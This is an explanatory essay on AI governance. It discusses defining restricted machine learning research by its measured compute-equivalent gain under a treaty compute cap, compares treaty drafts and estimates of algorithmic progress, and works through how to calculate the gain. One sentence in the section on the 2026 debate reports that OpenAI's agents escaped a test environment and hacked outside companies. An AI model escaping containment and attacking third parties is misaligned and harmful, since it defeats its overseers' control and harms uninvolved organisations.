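# Defining restricted machine learning research by measured capability gain at fixed compute

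## Why a limit on training compute raises the question of restricting research

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and several proposals for slowing AI development would set a legal limit on that number. Researchers could still produce stronger models under such a limit by finding training methods that get more out of the same operations. Some proposals therefore also create a category of *restricted research*, meaning research that an agreement or law bans or places under supervision. One option is to define this category by measured effect, restricting research if it lets the same computing power produce a model that is more capable by more than a set amount.

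### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

*Training compute* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

A language model learns by predicting text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss changes smoothly as a model improves, but it gives little idea of what the model can do. Researchers measure that with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of scored tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. Benchmark scores reflect practical ability more closely than loss does, but a benchmark stops being informative once most models score near the top.

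Loss falls in a fairly regular way as training compute grows. A *scaling law* is a curve relating the two, which researchers fit to a series of training runs of different sizes. The numbers below are invented, for a case where every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth. (Real curves flatten out eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
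|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| 10²² | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| 10²³ | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.19 | 1.97 |

Loss falls down each column as compute increases, and across each row as the method improves. At 10²³ FLOP the new method reaches a loss of 2.19, which the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach. The new method therefore lowers loss as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, and this factor of ten is called its compute-equivalent gain.

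Improvement that gives more capability for the same compute, or the same capability for less, is called *algorithmic progress*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" because much of the improvement may come from better training data and comparatively little from new algorithms.

### What a cap does, and what better methods do to it

A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the training compute of a single model. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would likely be catastrophic, published a draft treaty between the United States and China that includes such a cap. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP would be monitored and those above 10²⁴ banned. By 2025, about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, more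 than ten times the proposed limit. Compute is easier to regulate than software because NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces.

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the best lawful model in the table has a loss of 2.19 with the old method and 1.97 with the new one. A loss of 1.97 used to require 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who uses the new method therefore obeys the cap and still gets a model of the kind that the cap ruled out when it came into force.

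The Chinese developer Qwen released a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B, and about seven and a half months later a smaller one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which beat it on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) makes this comparison and puts the smaller model's training compute at roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked the larger model and allowed the smaller, better one.

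### How fast methods improve

How long a cap stays useful depends on how fast algorithmic progress is, and nobody knows that rate well. Researchers express it as a yearly factor. At 3× per year, a developer needs a third of the compute that the same result took a year earlier.

The standard reference is Ho and colleagues (2024), who covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), and a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also reflect some *post-training*, in which developers refine the model, for instance by teaching it to reason at length before it answers. MIRI's figure of December 2025 is the highest of the four. Epoch AI reviewed them all and added its own best guess.

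| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| MIRI (2025) | Catch-up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16× or 60×, depending on the average | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall view of 20× |
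| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, with post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured *catch-up* progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress *at the frontier* is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability that anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute.

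Thin data accounts for much of the rest. An estimate needs each model's release date, capability score and training compute, and developers often don't disclose the compute. MIRI took a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, found the successive models that reached each level with the least compute so far, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly factor. Across the nine levels that carry weight in the average, the slopes run from about 9× to about 30,000× per year. The highest value comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with a great deal of compute, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less. A week of research can't explain that difference in compute. Without this level, the weighted mean falls from 57× (which MIRI rounds to 60×) to about 25×, while the median stays close to 16×. A reader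 of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove its result, but a rerun without either model still gave 44×. The median of 16× still looks like the more reliable figure.

The statistical models also have problems. One relies on the false assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given moment, and Whitfill argued that this could throw the estimated growth rate off by as much as a factor of nine. Developers also increasingly tune AI models to do well on benchmarks, and recent models use far more compute while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Both trends make progress in training look faster than it is. Epoch AI warns that its own guess might change from one day to the next.

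The data behind the four published estimates also stop in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, singled out the pace of AI's advance since roughly that summer as a reason for concern, so rates from earlier years may already be out of date.

### How long a cap would last

Suppose today's methods would need 100 times the capped compute to produce a model that regulators judge dangerous. This factor is the *headroom*. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *p* each year, a headroom of *H* lasts log *H* / log *p* years. A headroom of 100 lasts a little over four years at 3× per year, two years at 10×, and just over one year at 60×.

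Progress under a cap may be slower than the historical record suggests, for two reasons. First, the fast catch-up rates apply only up to the level of the best models that existed before the cap, since those can serve as teachers. Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't let a developer exceed the best capability already reached at a given compute. Second, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gained between an older type of network and modern ones to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If the law fixes the size of training runs, that benefit stops growing. However, the paper's experiments were tiny, and it extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude, so it would be rash to conclude from it that a cap would stay effective without restrictions on research.

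MIRI's draft restricts research and also lets a technical body revise the compute thresholds, so the cap could be lowered every year to keep up. But at 10× per year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² within two years, and compliance is very hard to check at that size. The draft monitors only chip clusters above the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100s, about what a well-funded university lab owns. Sixteen H100s, running at 40% of a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Developers could therefore break the lowered cap on clusters too small to be monitored, which is the strongest practical reason for slowing the research itself.

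### The debate in 2026

Calls to slow AI down came from inside the industry this year. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, appeared a week after the disclosure, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asks for US support for an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not call for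 using them yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the letter, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

Since then people have disagreed mainly about the mechanism. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve capabilities more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause but proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. One such limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) judged this too weak, projecting that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and argued for a pause followed by an international deal. A third plan would limit the share of its compute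 that each company uses to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI, by a year. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained, with some justice, that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out.

### Four ways to draw the line

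A rule that limits research must define which research it covers. Lawmakers could do this by topic, listing forbidden subjects such as decentralised training or more efficient AI chips. They could do it by the size of the experiment, requiring permission for anything above a set amount of compute, whatever its purpose. Or they could do it by actor, restricting the few companies at the frontier but not universities.

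An *effect-based definition* uses none of these. Under it, research is restricted if it cuts the compute needed for a given result by more than the threshold, whether the gain comes from a new algorithm or better training data. A week's work by one student can therefore be restricted, while a huge experiment at a leading laboratory that yields no such gain is not.

Even schemes built on another principle tend to need some notion of effect on capabilities. The full version of the compute-share plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has to sort a company's computing jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. It counts a job as advancing capabilities if it has any positive effect on them. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. With no minimum size, their test could catch a safety experiment that happens to make training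 slightly more efficient. A numerical threshold would let small gains through, but it requires a way to measure them.

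## Definitions by effect in treaty drafts, and the argument for them

At least three treaty drafts published since 2023 define some AI research by its effect, either on what models can do or on what they cost to build. None sets a numerical threshold for that effect. Two would restrict research on this basis, and a few adverbs determine whether the restrictions cover almost everyone who works on training methods or only the people behind rare breakthroughs.

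### The wording of three drafts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the earliest of the three drafts in 2023. Its main provision caps the compute used to develop an AI system, initially at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, architectures or techniques, however small, that makes AI more capable or reduces the compute, data, time or money needed to develop advanced systems. However, the term never appears in the operative articles, so the definition has no legal effect. The draft instead accounts for better methods by having states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, because Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to need less and less compute.

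The second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This draft does restrict research. Its *Article VIII* covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most advanced ones) if they "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It again sets no minimum size for the improvement. Most of the article's other conditions are defined by topic: decentralised training, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and the manufacture and design of AI chips.

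The draft's *Article II* defines what counts as a method. Its list includes network architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), the selection and generation of training data, and post-training. It excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting. Because "efficiency" extends to deployment and use, a training method that saves no training compute still falls under the article if the finished model takes less compute to run. A compute-equivalent gain compares only training compute, so it would not capture that saving.

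MIRI's agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the wording. Its Article VIII covers better training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop such systems. The agreement permits and even encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, provided it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This exemption also depends on effect, so a technique invented for drug discovery is no longer exempt if it turns out to make general-purpose models much better.

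The definitions also differ in how certain the improvement must be, which matters for experiments that fail. Miotti and Wasil's definition requires that an advance *lead to* an improvement, while the two later drafts cover work that *would* bring one. In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues go further and include research that *might* bring one. A promising idea that turns out to have no effect meets only the "might" standard, though nobody could have known it would fail when the experiment began.

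### A 1% gain and a 50% gain

Suppose one team finds a training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.01, and another team finds one with a gain of 1.5. In everyday terms these are efficiency gains of 1% and 50%. The first method needs about 99% of the old compute for the same result and the second about 67%. If algorithmic progress runs at 3× per year, the first is worth a little over three days of it and the second a little over four months. (A law would have to be careful with percentages here, since a method that *saves* 50% of the compute has a gain of 2, not 1.5.)

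| Draft | Condition on size | 1% gain | 50% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | None | Meets the definition, with no legal effect | Meets the definition, with no legal effect |
| Book's draft (2025) | None | Restricted | Restricted |
| MIRI's agreement (November 2025) | "Significantly" or "dramatically" | Not restricted by the article, but within the ban described in the notes | Unclear from the article, but within the ban described in the notes |

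Read literally, the book's draft would also classify routine maintenance of training code as restricted research, because it covers even a software fix that makes training 0.1% cheaper.

The 50% gain is a difficult case for MIRI's agreement. The closest thing to a benchmark is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Scher and colleagues give as an example of unusually fast progress. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress. If that is what "dramatically" means, a method with a 1.5-fold gain falls far short. But the same method can also be described as raising capability at fixed compute, and then it only has to do so "significantly", which sounds like a lower threshold. The article often applies two adverbs of different strength to the same effect, and lawyers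 on each side would choose the one that suited their case.

Scher and colleagues make this worse in their notes by extending the ban to any work that "might make AIs more efficient to train", which covers the 1% gain that the article allows.

I suspect the conflict comes from their reasons for restricting research in the first place.

Scher and colleagues distinguish steady algorithmic progress from sudden jumps like the transformer. A ban on "dramatic" improvements addresses the jumps. The steady progress may consist of many gains that nobody would call dramatic, and stopping it takes wording closer to that in the notes. Scher and colleagues hope for a restriction with negligible collateral damage outside AI, but they accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

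Their notes on the compute cap contain a good argument for putting a number in Article VIII as well. They point out that quantitative caps are common in international agreements because such caps prevent disputes over how to read qualitative language. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The book's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also includes best-guess figures for training runs and chip clusters in the treaty text to make it feel more concrete, but it has no figure for research.

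### Controlled and Banned research

Meeting the definition doesn't automatically make work illegal. Under both later drafts, a Research Controls division sorts all restricted research into two classes. Governments must monitor *Controlled* research and open it to the division for review. They must prevent *Banned* research and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. So even under the book's draft, the team with the 1% gain might face only supervision. Neither draft gives a criterion for the split, but a numerical rule could supply one by setting a lower threshold for supervision and a higher one for prohibition.

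The division can also reinterpret the categories and propose new boundaries. In MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body may change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council's initial members, the United States and China, each hold a veto. The book's draft has the same thirty-day rule, but its council has fifteen members and can decide by majority.

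For now, then, the definition amounts to a short description plus a committee. After the agreement came out, one of its authors said that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII. The matter was still open in June 2026, when Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogued 28 ways of checking compliance with a research ban and left aside which research it should cover. (Scher uses "restricted research" there for the Banned class only.)

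A committee can respond to discoveries that no drafter foresaw, but researchers can't tell beforehand where they stand, and companies have an incentive to press for lenient readings. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez argued for bright lines in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). She criticized proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction, a definition that courts could apply only after the event. She wants the law to forbid measurable precursors instead, much as nuclear rules use quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The issue is current, since Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that bills in the United States and Britain now seek to ban superintelligent AI.

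A threshold on compute-equivalent gain would be a precursor rule in this sense, because it applies before anyone builds the dangerous model. But the comparison with plutonium is imperfect, because nobody can measure a gain until someone has invented the method and trained models with it, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without detonating it.

Definitions by effect are also harder to enforce than definitions by novelty. Scher gives the example of an AI reviewer that flags code as restricted because it contains a novel training algorithm. A reviewer can notice novelty by reading the code, and MIRI's whitelist of approved techniques for larger training runs relies on the same kind of check. But someone has to run the new algorithm to find out whether its gain is 1.05 or 1.5. Scher also considers monitoring AI chips' activity, for instance through their power draw, and warns that most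 realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce that way.

### What a usable rule would have to fix

Imagine that a laboratory announces a method that is "50% more efficient" and a regulator has to decide whether it was restricted research. The announcement settles almost nothing until the law has fixed six things:

- The reference benchmark, because a new way of filtering training data might raise mathematics scores a great deal and leave everything else where it was.
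- The baseline recipe. At 3× per year, ordinary current practice is about nine times as efficient as a recipe from two years ago, so against an old enough baseline a developer with no new ideas would break the law.
- The reference compute. Scher notes that the benefit of several important innovations differs between small and large training runs, so the method might have a gain of 1.5 at one scale and none at another.
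- The threshold itself, stated as a factor and not as an ambiguous percentage.
- The unit of work. If the method combines five techniques, the law has to treat it as one piece of research or as five, and the answer may decide whether anything exceeds the threshold.
- The standard of proof, including who carries the burden. A regulator who must prove that a gain exceeds 1.5 will restrict less than one who may assume so until the laboratory proves otherwise.

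The three drafts specify none of these. That is understandable, since they were written as starting points for negotiation, but it means that the argument for defining research by effect has to be made without a worked-out example.

### The argument in five premises

The case for an effect-based definition is attractive because it ties the restriction to the reason for having one. If better methods undermine a compute cap, the law should restrict the work that improves methods enough to matter and leave the rest alone. Spelled out, this needs five premises:

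1. Research matters by what it adds to the capability that developers can reach under the cap.
2. A single number can express that addition.
3. Someone can measure the number using only the compute that the law permits.
4. Regulators can assign the gain to a particular piece of work.
5. They learn of it early enough for a rule to act.

If all five hold, lawmakers can choose a threshold and restrict exactly the work that exceeds it.

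The premises can fail independently. A method might help with programming but hurt translation, so a single number would hide the difference. Its gain might appear only in training runs larger than the law allows. Two techniques might each be useless alone but valuable together, so nobody could be singled out as responsible. And a researcher can measure a large gain only after making the discovery. MIRI's agreement provides for reporting inadvertent discoveries, which implies that MIRI expects this last problem to arise.

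Unlike the other four premises, Premise 1 concerns what the law should target, and people could still dispute it even if measurement were perfect.

### Does only the gain under the cap matter?

Almost by definition, developers who obey a compute cap can get a more capable model only through better methods or better data. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gave this as the reason for pairing a cap with a research ban.

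Regulators can also use the premise to judge the size of a gain. With a headroom of 100, a gain by a factor of *g* uses up a share log *g* / log 100 of the distance to a dangerous model. A 1% gain uses about 0.2%, a 50% gain about 9%, and another advance as large as the transformer's estimated gain about 43%. By this measure, regulators could reasonably ignore a single 1% gain but would find it hard to ignore one of 50%.

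But some research threatens a cap without adding anything to what lawful models can do. Decentralised training, which spreads one training run over many small sites, may well waste compute and so have a gain below 1, yet it could let a developer exceed the cap where inspectors aren't looking. A method that helps only above 10²⁴ FLOP would be useful only to a government that secretly breaks the agreement. Both later drafts rightly restrict decentralised training by topic. Premise 1 can support only the clause of a research ban that covers better training methods.

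A more troublesome case is work that produces little or no gain of its own but opens a new line of research. Suppose a group designs a new kind of network that only matches the baseline recipe, a gain of 1.0. Over the next two years a dozen other papers remove its faults, and the final version has a gain of 5. The first paper made the later work possible and arguably mattered more than any of the others, but it contributed nothing by the measure in premise 1.

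A defender of the premise can answer that no model became more dangerous until the gains appeared, and that the rule would apply when they did. This answer is fair if the path from the first paper to the large gain is long, because regulators then have several chances to apply the rule. It is much weaker if the groundwork leaves only a short last step. Anyone who has read the published papers could then take that step, perhaps on a cluster too small for inspectors to find, and the law cannot take back what they have learned. Scher and colleagues have a related worry, that major innovations could come with little warning. The example above is hypothetical, so it shows that the measure can miss something important, but how much it usually misses is an empirical question.

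One could try to save premise 1 by crediting each piece of work with the later gains it is likely to make possible, but the number would then be a forecast. Scher, discussing a requirement to register research plans in advance, observes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The change therefore gives up premise 3, which requires a measurable number, and probably premise 5 as well. Banning everything that *might* lead to a large gain avoids the forecast, but it makes the law as broad as MIRI's notes, and the threshold was meant to avoid that breadth.

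It is probably better to accept that measured gain misses some groundwork and to use the Controlled class for it. Regulators could watch a new line of research while its gains are small and ban particular work once the gains grow. The book's draft already provides a basis for this, since it restricts research into approaches beyond machine learning however badly they perform. Within machine learning, regulators would have to choose which new lines to watch by topic or expert judgement, because an idea about to transform the field and one going nowhere can both show a gain of 1.0.

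## Compute-equivalent gain: definition and calculation

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a training method expresses its improvement in loss or in a benchmark score as a multiple of training compute. Researchers use two definitions, which can give different numbers for the same method.

### The saving form and the mirror form

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain by what the new method saves. Take an old method A, a new method A′ and a fixed measure of performance, such as loss on a given set of texts. The gain is the function *f* for which

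A′ with compute *C* / *f*(*C*) performs as well as A with compute *C*.

The CEG multiplier is the value of *f* at a chosen reference compute, *C*₀. If *f*(10²⁴) = 2, the new method needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP to match an old-method run of 10²⁴ FLOP. "Method" means everything except the amount of compute, so it includes the network architecture, the optimiser and the balance between model size and data.

The reverse calculation starts from the new method, A′. If A′ is trained with compute *C*, the factor *g*(*C*) is how many times as much compute A would need to match it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced CEG with this definition. *SNOO* (2025), which tests a new optimiser, reports the same quantity as a "compute factor".

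The two forms satisfy *g*(*C*) = *f*(*C* × *g*(*C*)), because the matching old-method run uses compute *C* × *g*(*C*). They agree if the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with scale, the mirror form gives the larger number.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If those numbers are savings and the gain keeps growing at the same pace, the mirror form, which measures how much more compute the predecessor would need to match the new design, is about 4.8 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 4.5 would then restrict the design under the mirror form but allow it under the savings form.

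A treaty should probably use the saving form. If the reference compute is set at the cap, the saving form requires only runs at or below the cap, while the mirror form requires an old-method run above it. That run would be illegal, so someone would have to extrapolate its result.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Text is partly random, so loss has a floor. Researchers call the part above the floor the *reducible* loss because more compute can remove it. They often measure loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A drop of 0.03 nats means the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) roughly 3% more probability.

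Suppose the baseline recipe has a loss of 3.4 nats at the reference compute, made up of a floor of 1.9 and a reducible loss of 1.5. The reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15:

*R*(*C*) = 1.5 × (*C* / *C*₀)^(−0.15)

A new method, trained with the same compute, lowers the loss by 0.03 nats. Its reducible loss is 1.47, or 98% of the baseline's. To find the gain, solve for the factor *g* by which the baseline's compute would have to grow:

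1.5 × *g*^(−0.15) = 1.47, so *g* = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.14

If the new method's curve has the same floor and the same exponent, the saving form also gives 1.14.

If the exponent is 0.05 and everything else stays the same, the gain becomes 0.98^(−1/0.05), or about 1.50. With an exponent of 0.15, doubling the baseline's compute lowers the loss by about 0.15 nats, so an improvement of 0.03 is equivalent to a fifth of a doubling. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the same improvement is equivalent to nearly three fifths of a doubling. Both calculations use the same results from the two training runs at *C*₀. The gain therefore depends on the fitted curve as much as on the experiment, and with a threshold of 1.3, the curve would determine whether the method was legal.

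Published exponents differ by about this much. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM, an older type of network. They also cite 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who used different text and split it into tokens differently. With these exponents, the 0.03-nat improvement would have a gain of 1.24, 1.35 and 1.14 respectively. A regulator therefore has to fit an exponent to the designated baseline on the designated text rather than take one from the literature.

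The floor is also uncertain, but it matters less here. Fits to comparable text collections put it between about 1.7 and 2.0 nats. With the exponent unchanged, floors in that range give gains between 1.13 and 1.16. Gundlach and colleagues also found their totals more sensitive to exponents than to the floor. When they changed the gap between the two networks' exponents by a quarter in either direction, their extrapolated total gain of 3,360 became 485 or 35,860.

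A regulator who only needs to know whether a gain exceeds 1.5 can avoid the curve by training the baseline with *C*₀ and the new method with *C*₀ / 1.5. If the new method does at least as well, and if it improves steadily with compute, its gain in the saving form is at least 1.5. In the example with an exponent of 0.15, the new method would finish at 3.46 nats against the baseline's 3.40, so it would fall short of the threshold. This test requires an extra training run, and a close result would still be open to dispute.

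### Loss, hours, money and effective compute

Several other measures of progress look like a CEG but cannot stand in for one.

The most topical is a plain difference in loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training loss, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from this record that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code had been falling by 0.022 nats a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year since. The faster fall can't be read as a gain in efficiency, because part of it may come from larger training runs, and the rest can't be converted into compute without knowing how fast a baseline's loss on the same code falls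 as compute increases. On the illustrative baseline above, a fall of 0.156 nats would be equivalent to using about 2 times the compute if the exponent is 0.15, and about 9 times if it is 0.05.

Pre-training loss also leaves out a good deal of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to models that reason at length was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A CEG based on a benchmark could capture this gain, which a CEG based on pre-training loss would miss entirely.

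CEG does not count speed-ups that save hours but not operations. FlashAttention, a widely used program, speeds up training by moving data around the chip more efficiently, but it leaves the number of operations unchanged, so its CEG is 1. Software that raised the 16 H100s mentioned earlier from 40% to 60% of their peak speed would cut the time for a run of 10²² FLOP from about 18 days to 12. That would help a developer hide a training run from inspectors, but it would not give a law-abiding developer a better model. A rule based on CEG would allow such software, unlike the treaty draft in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

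A training recipe can save money and still have a CEG below 1 when judged by training compute alone. Developers often train a fairly small model on much more text than would be best for training efficiency, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this "overtraining" of frontier models at up to 100 times the compute-optimal level.

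The measure most closely related to CEG is *effective compute*, the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed to produce a given model. It equals the actual compute multiplied by the mirror form of the gain, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the method in the example has an effective compute of 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters like effective compute because it combines hardware and software in one figure. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, for instance, gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in the first year after AI takes over AI research. For the same reason, it would make a poor definition of restricted research, since a company that buys ten times as many chips raises its effective compute tenfold without discovering anything. Redwood Research also accounts for developers using better algorithms to run more copies of a model or faster ones,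 and CEG at fixed training compute would not measure either benefit.

### The survey that introduced the measure

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. The papers on these techniques used different benchmarks, and there is no obvious way to compare ten points on a mathematics test with ten points on a general knowledge test. Training compute gave them a common unit. Their calculation has four steps:

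1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that would reach the second result without the technique.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Each model should be trained compute-optimally, meaning no other balance of model size and data would give a better result for the same compute.

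"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" takes its data from published papers and reports no new experiments. It usually compares a small model that uses a technique with a larger model that doesn't. If the small model performs better, the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had no second model. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

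| Technique | CEG | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
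| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technology; more than 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, many had gains above 20, and they usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. These figures are far above a legal threshold of 1.5, but the gains were often confined to one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual numbers, though they thought the collection as a whole was informative.

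Estimates of compute-equivalent gain can vary widely with the models tested and the method of calculation. The gain of more than 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is and so inflated the gain. Repeating the estimate with Anthropic models, whose size and training text were probably better balanced, gave gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, though part of the drop came from using less mathematical tasks. For the cleaned scientific text, a direct comparison of two models gave a gain of more than 67 on a hard mathematics benchmark, while a curve fitted to the same family of models gave 1,700. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the fitted figure to 1.2 million. The researchers considered some of these estimates implausibly high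 and suspected that the curve had the wrong shape.

Two of their 13 estimates also compared models from different families, where other differences could account for the result. Comparisons between commercial models are especially unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, a pair much like Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that its CEG estimates for published models can't account for differences in training data, which companies often keep secret. Measuring the gain from a new method itself requires a controlled comparison in which everything else is held constant.

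### What to count as compute

Even a controlled comparison "at fixed compute" must specify which computation counts. A common estimate, found, for example, in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), is six operations per parameter per token of training text. This estimate covers only the final training run and excludes any earlier computation.

*Failed runs* are the simplest omission. If one run in four of the new method in the example collapses just before it finishes, a developer needs an average of 1.33 runs to get one good model. If the baseline never fails, the gain drops from 1.14 to 0.86, which makes the new method worse than the baseline. Counting failed runs can also favour a new method. If the baseline fails one run in four and the new method never fails, the gain is 1.33 even if the loss is unchanged.

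*Tuning* means searching for good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In their scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, using 5% of the compute-optimal amount of text for each trial. The eight trials together used about 40% as much compute as one compute-optimal run at that size. If the new method needs such a search before every run and the baseline doesn't, counting the search lowers a gain of 1.14 to about 0.82. But once a developer finds the right settings and publishes them, nobody else has to repeat the search.

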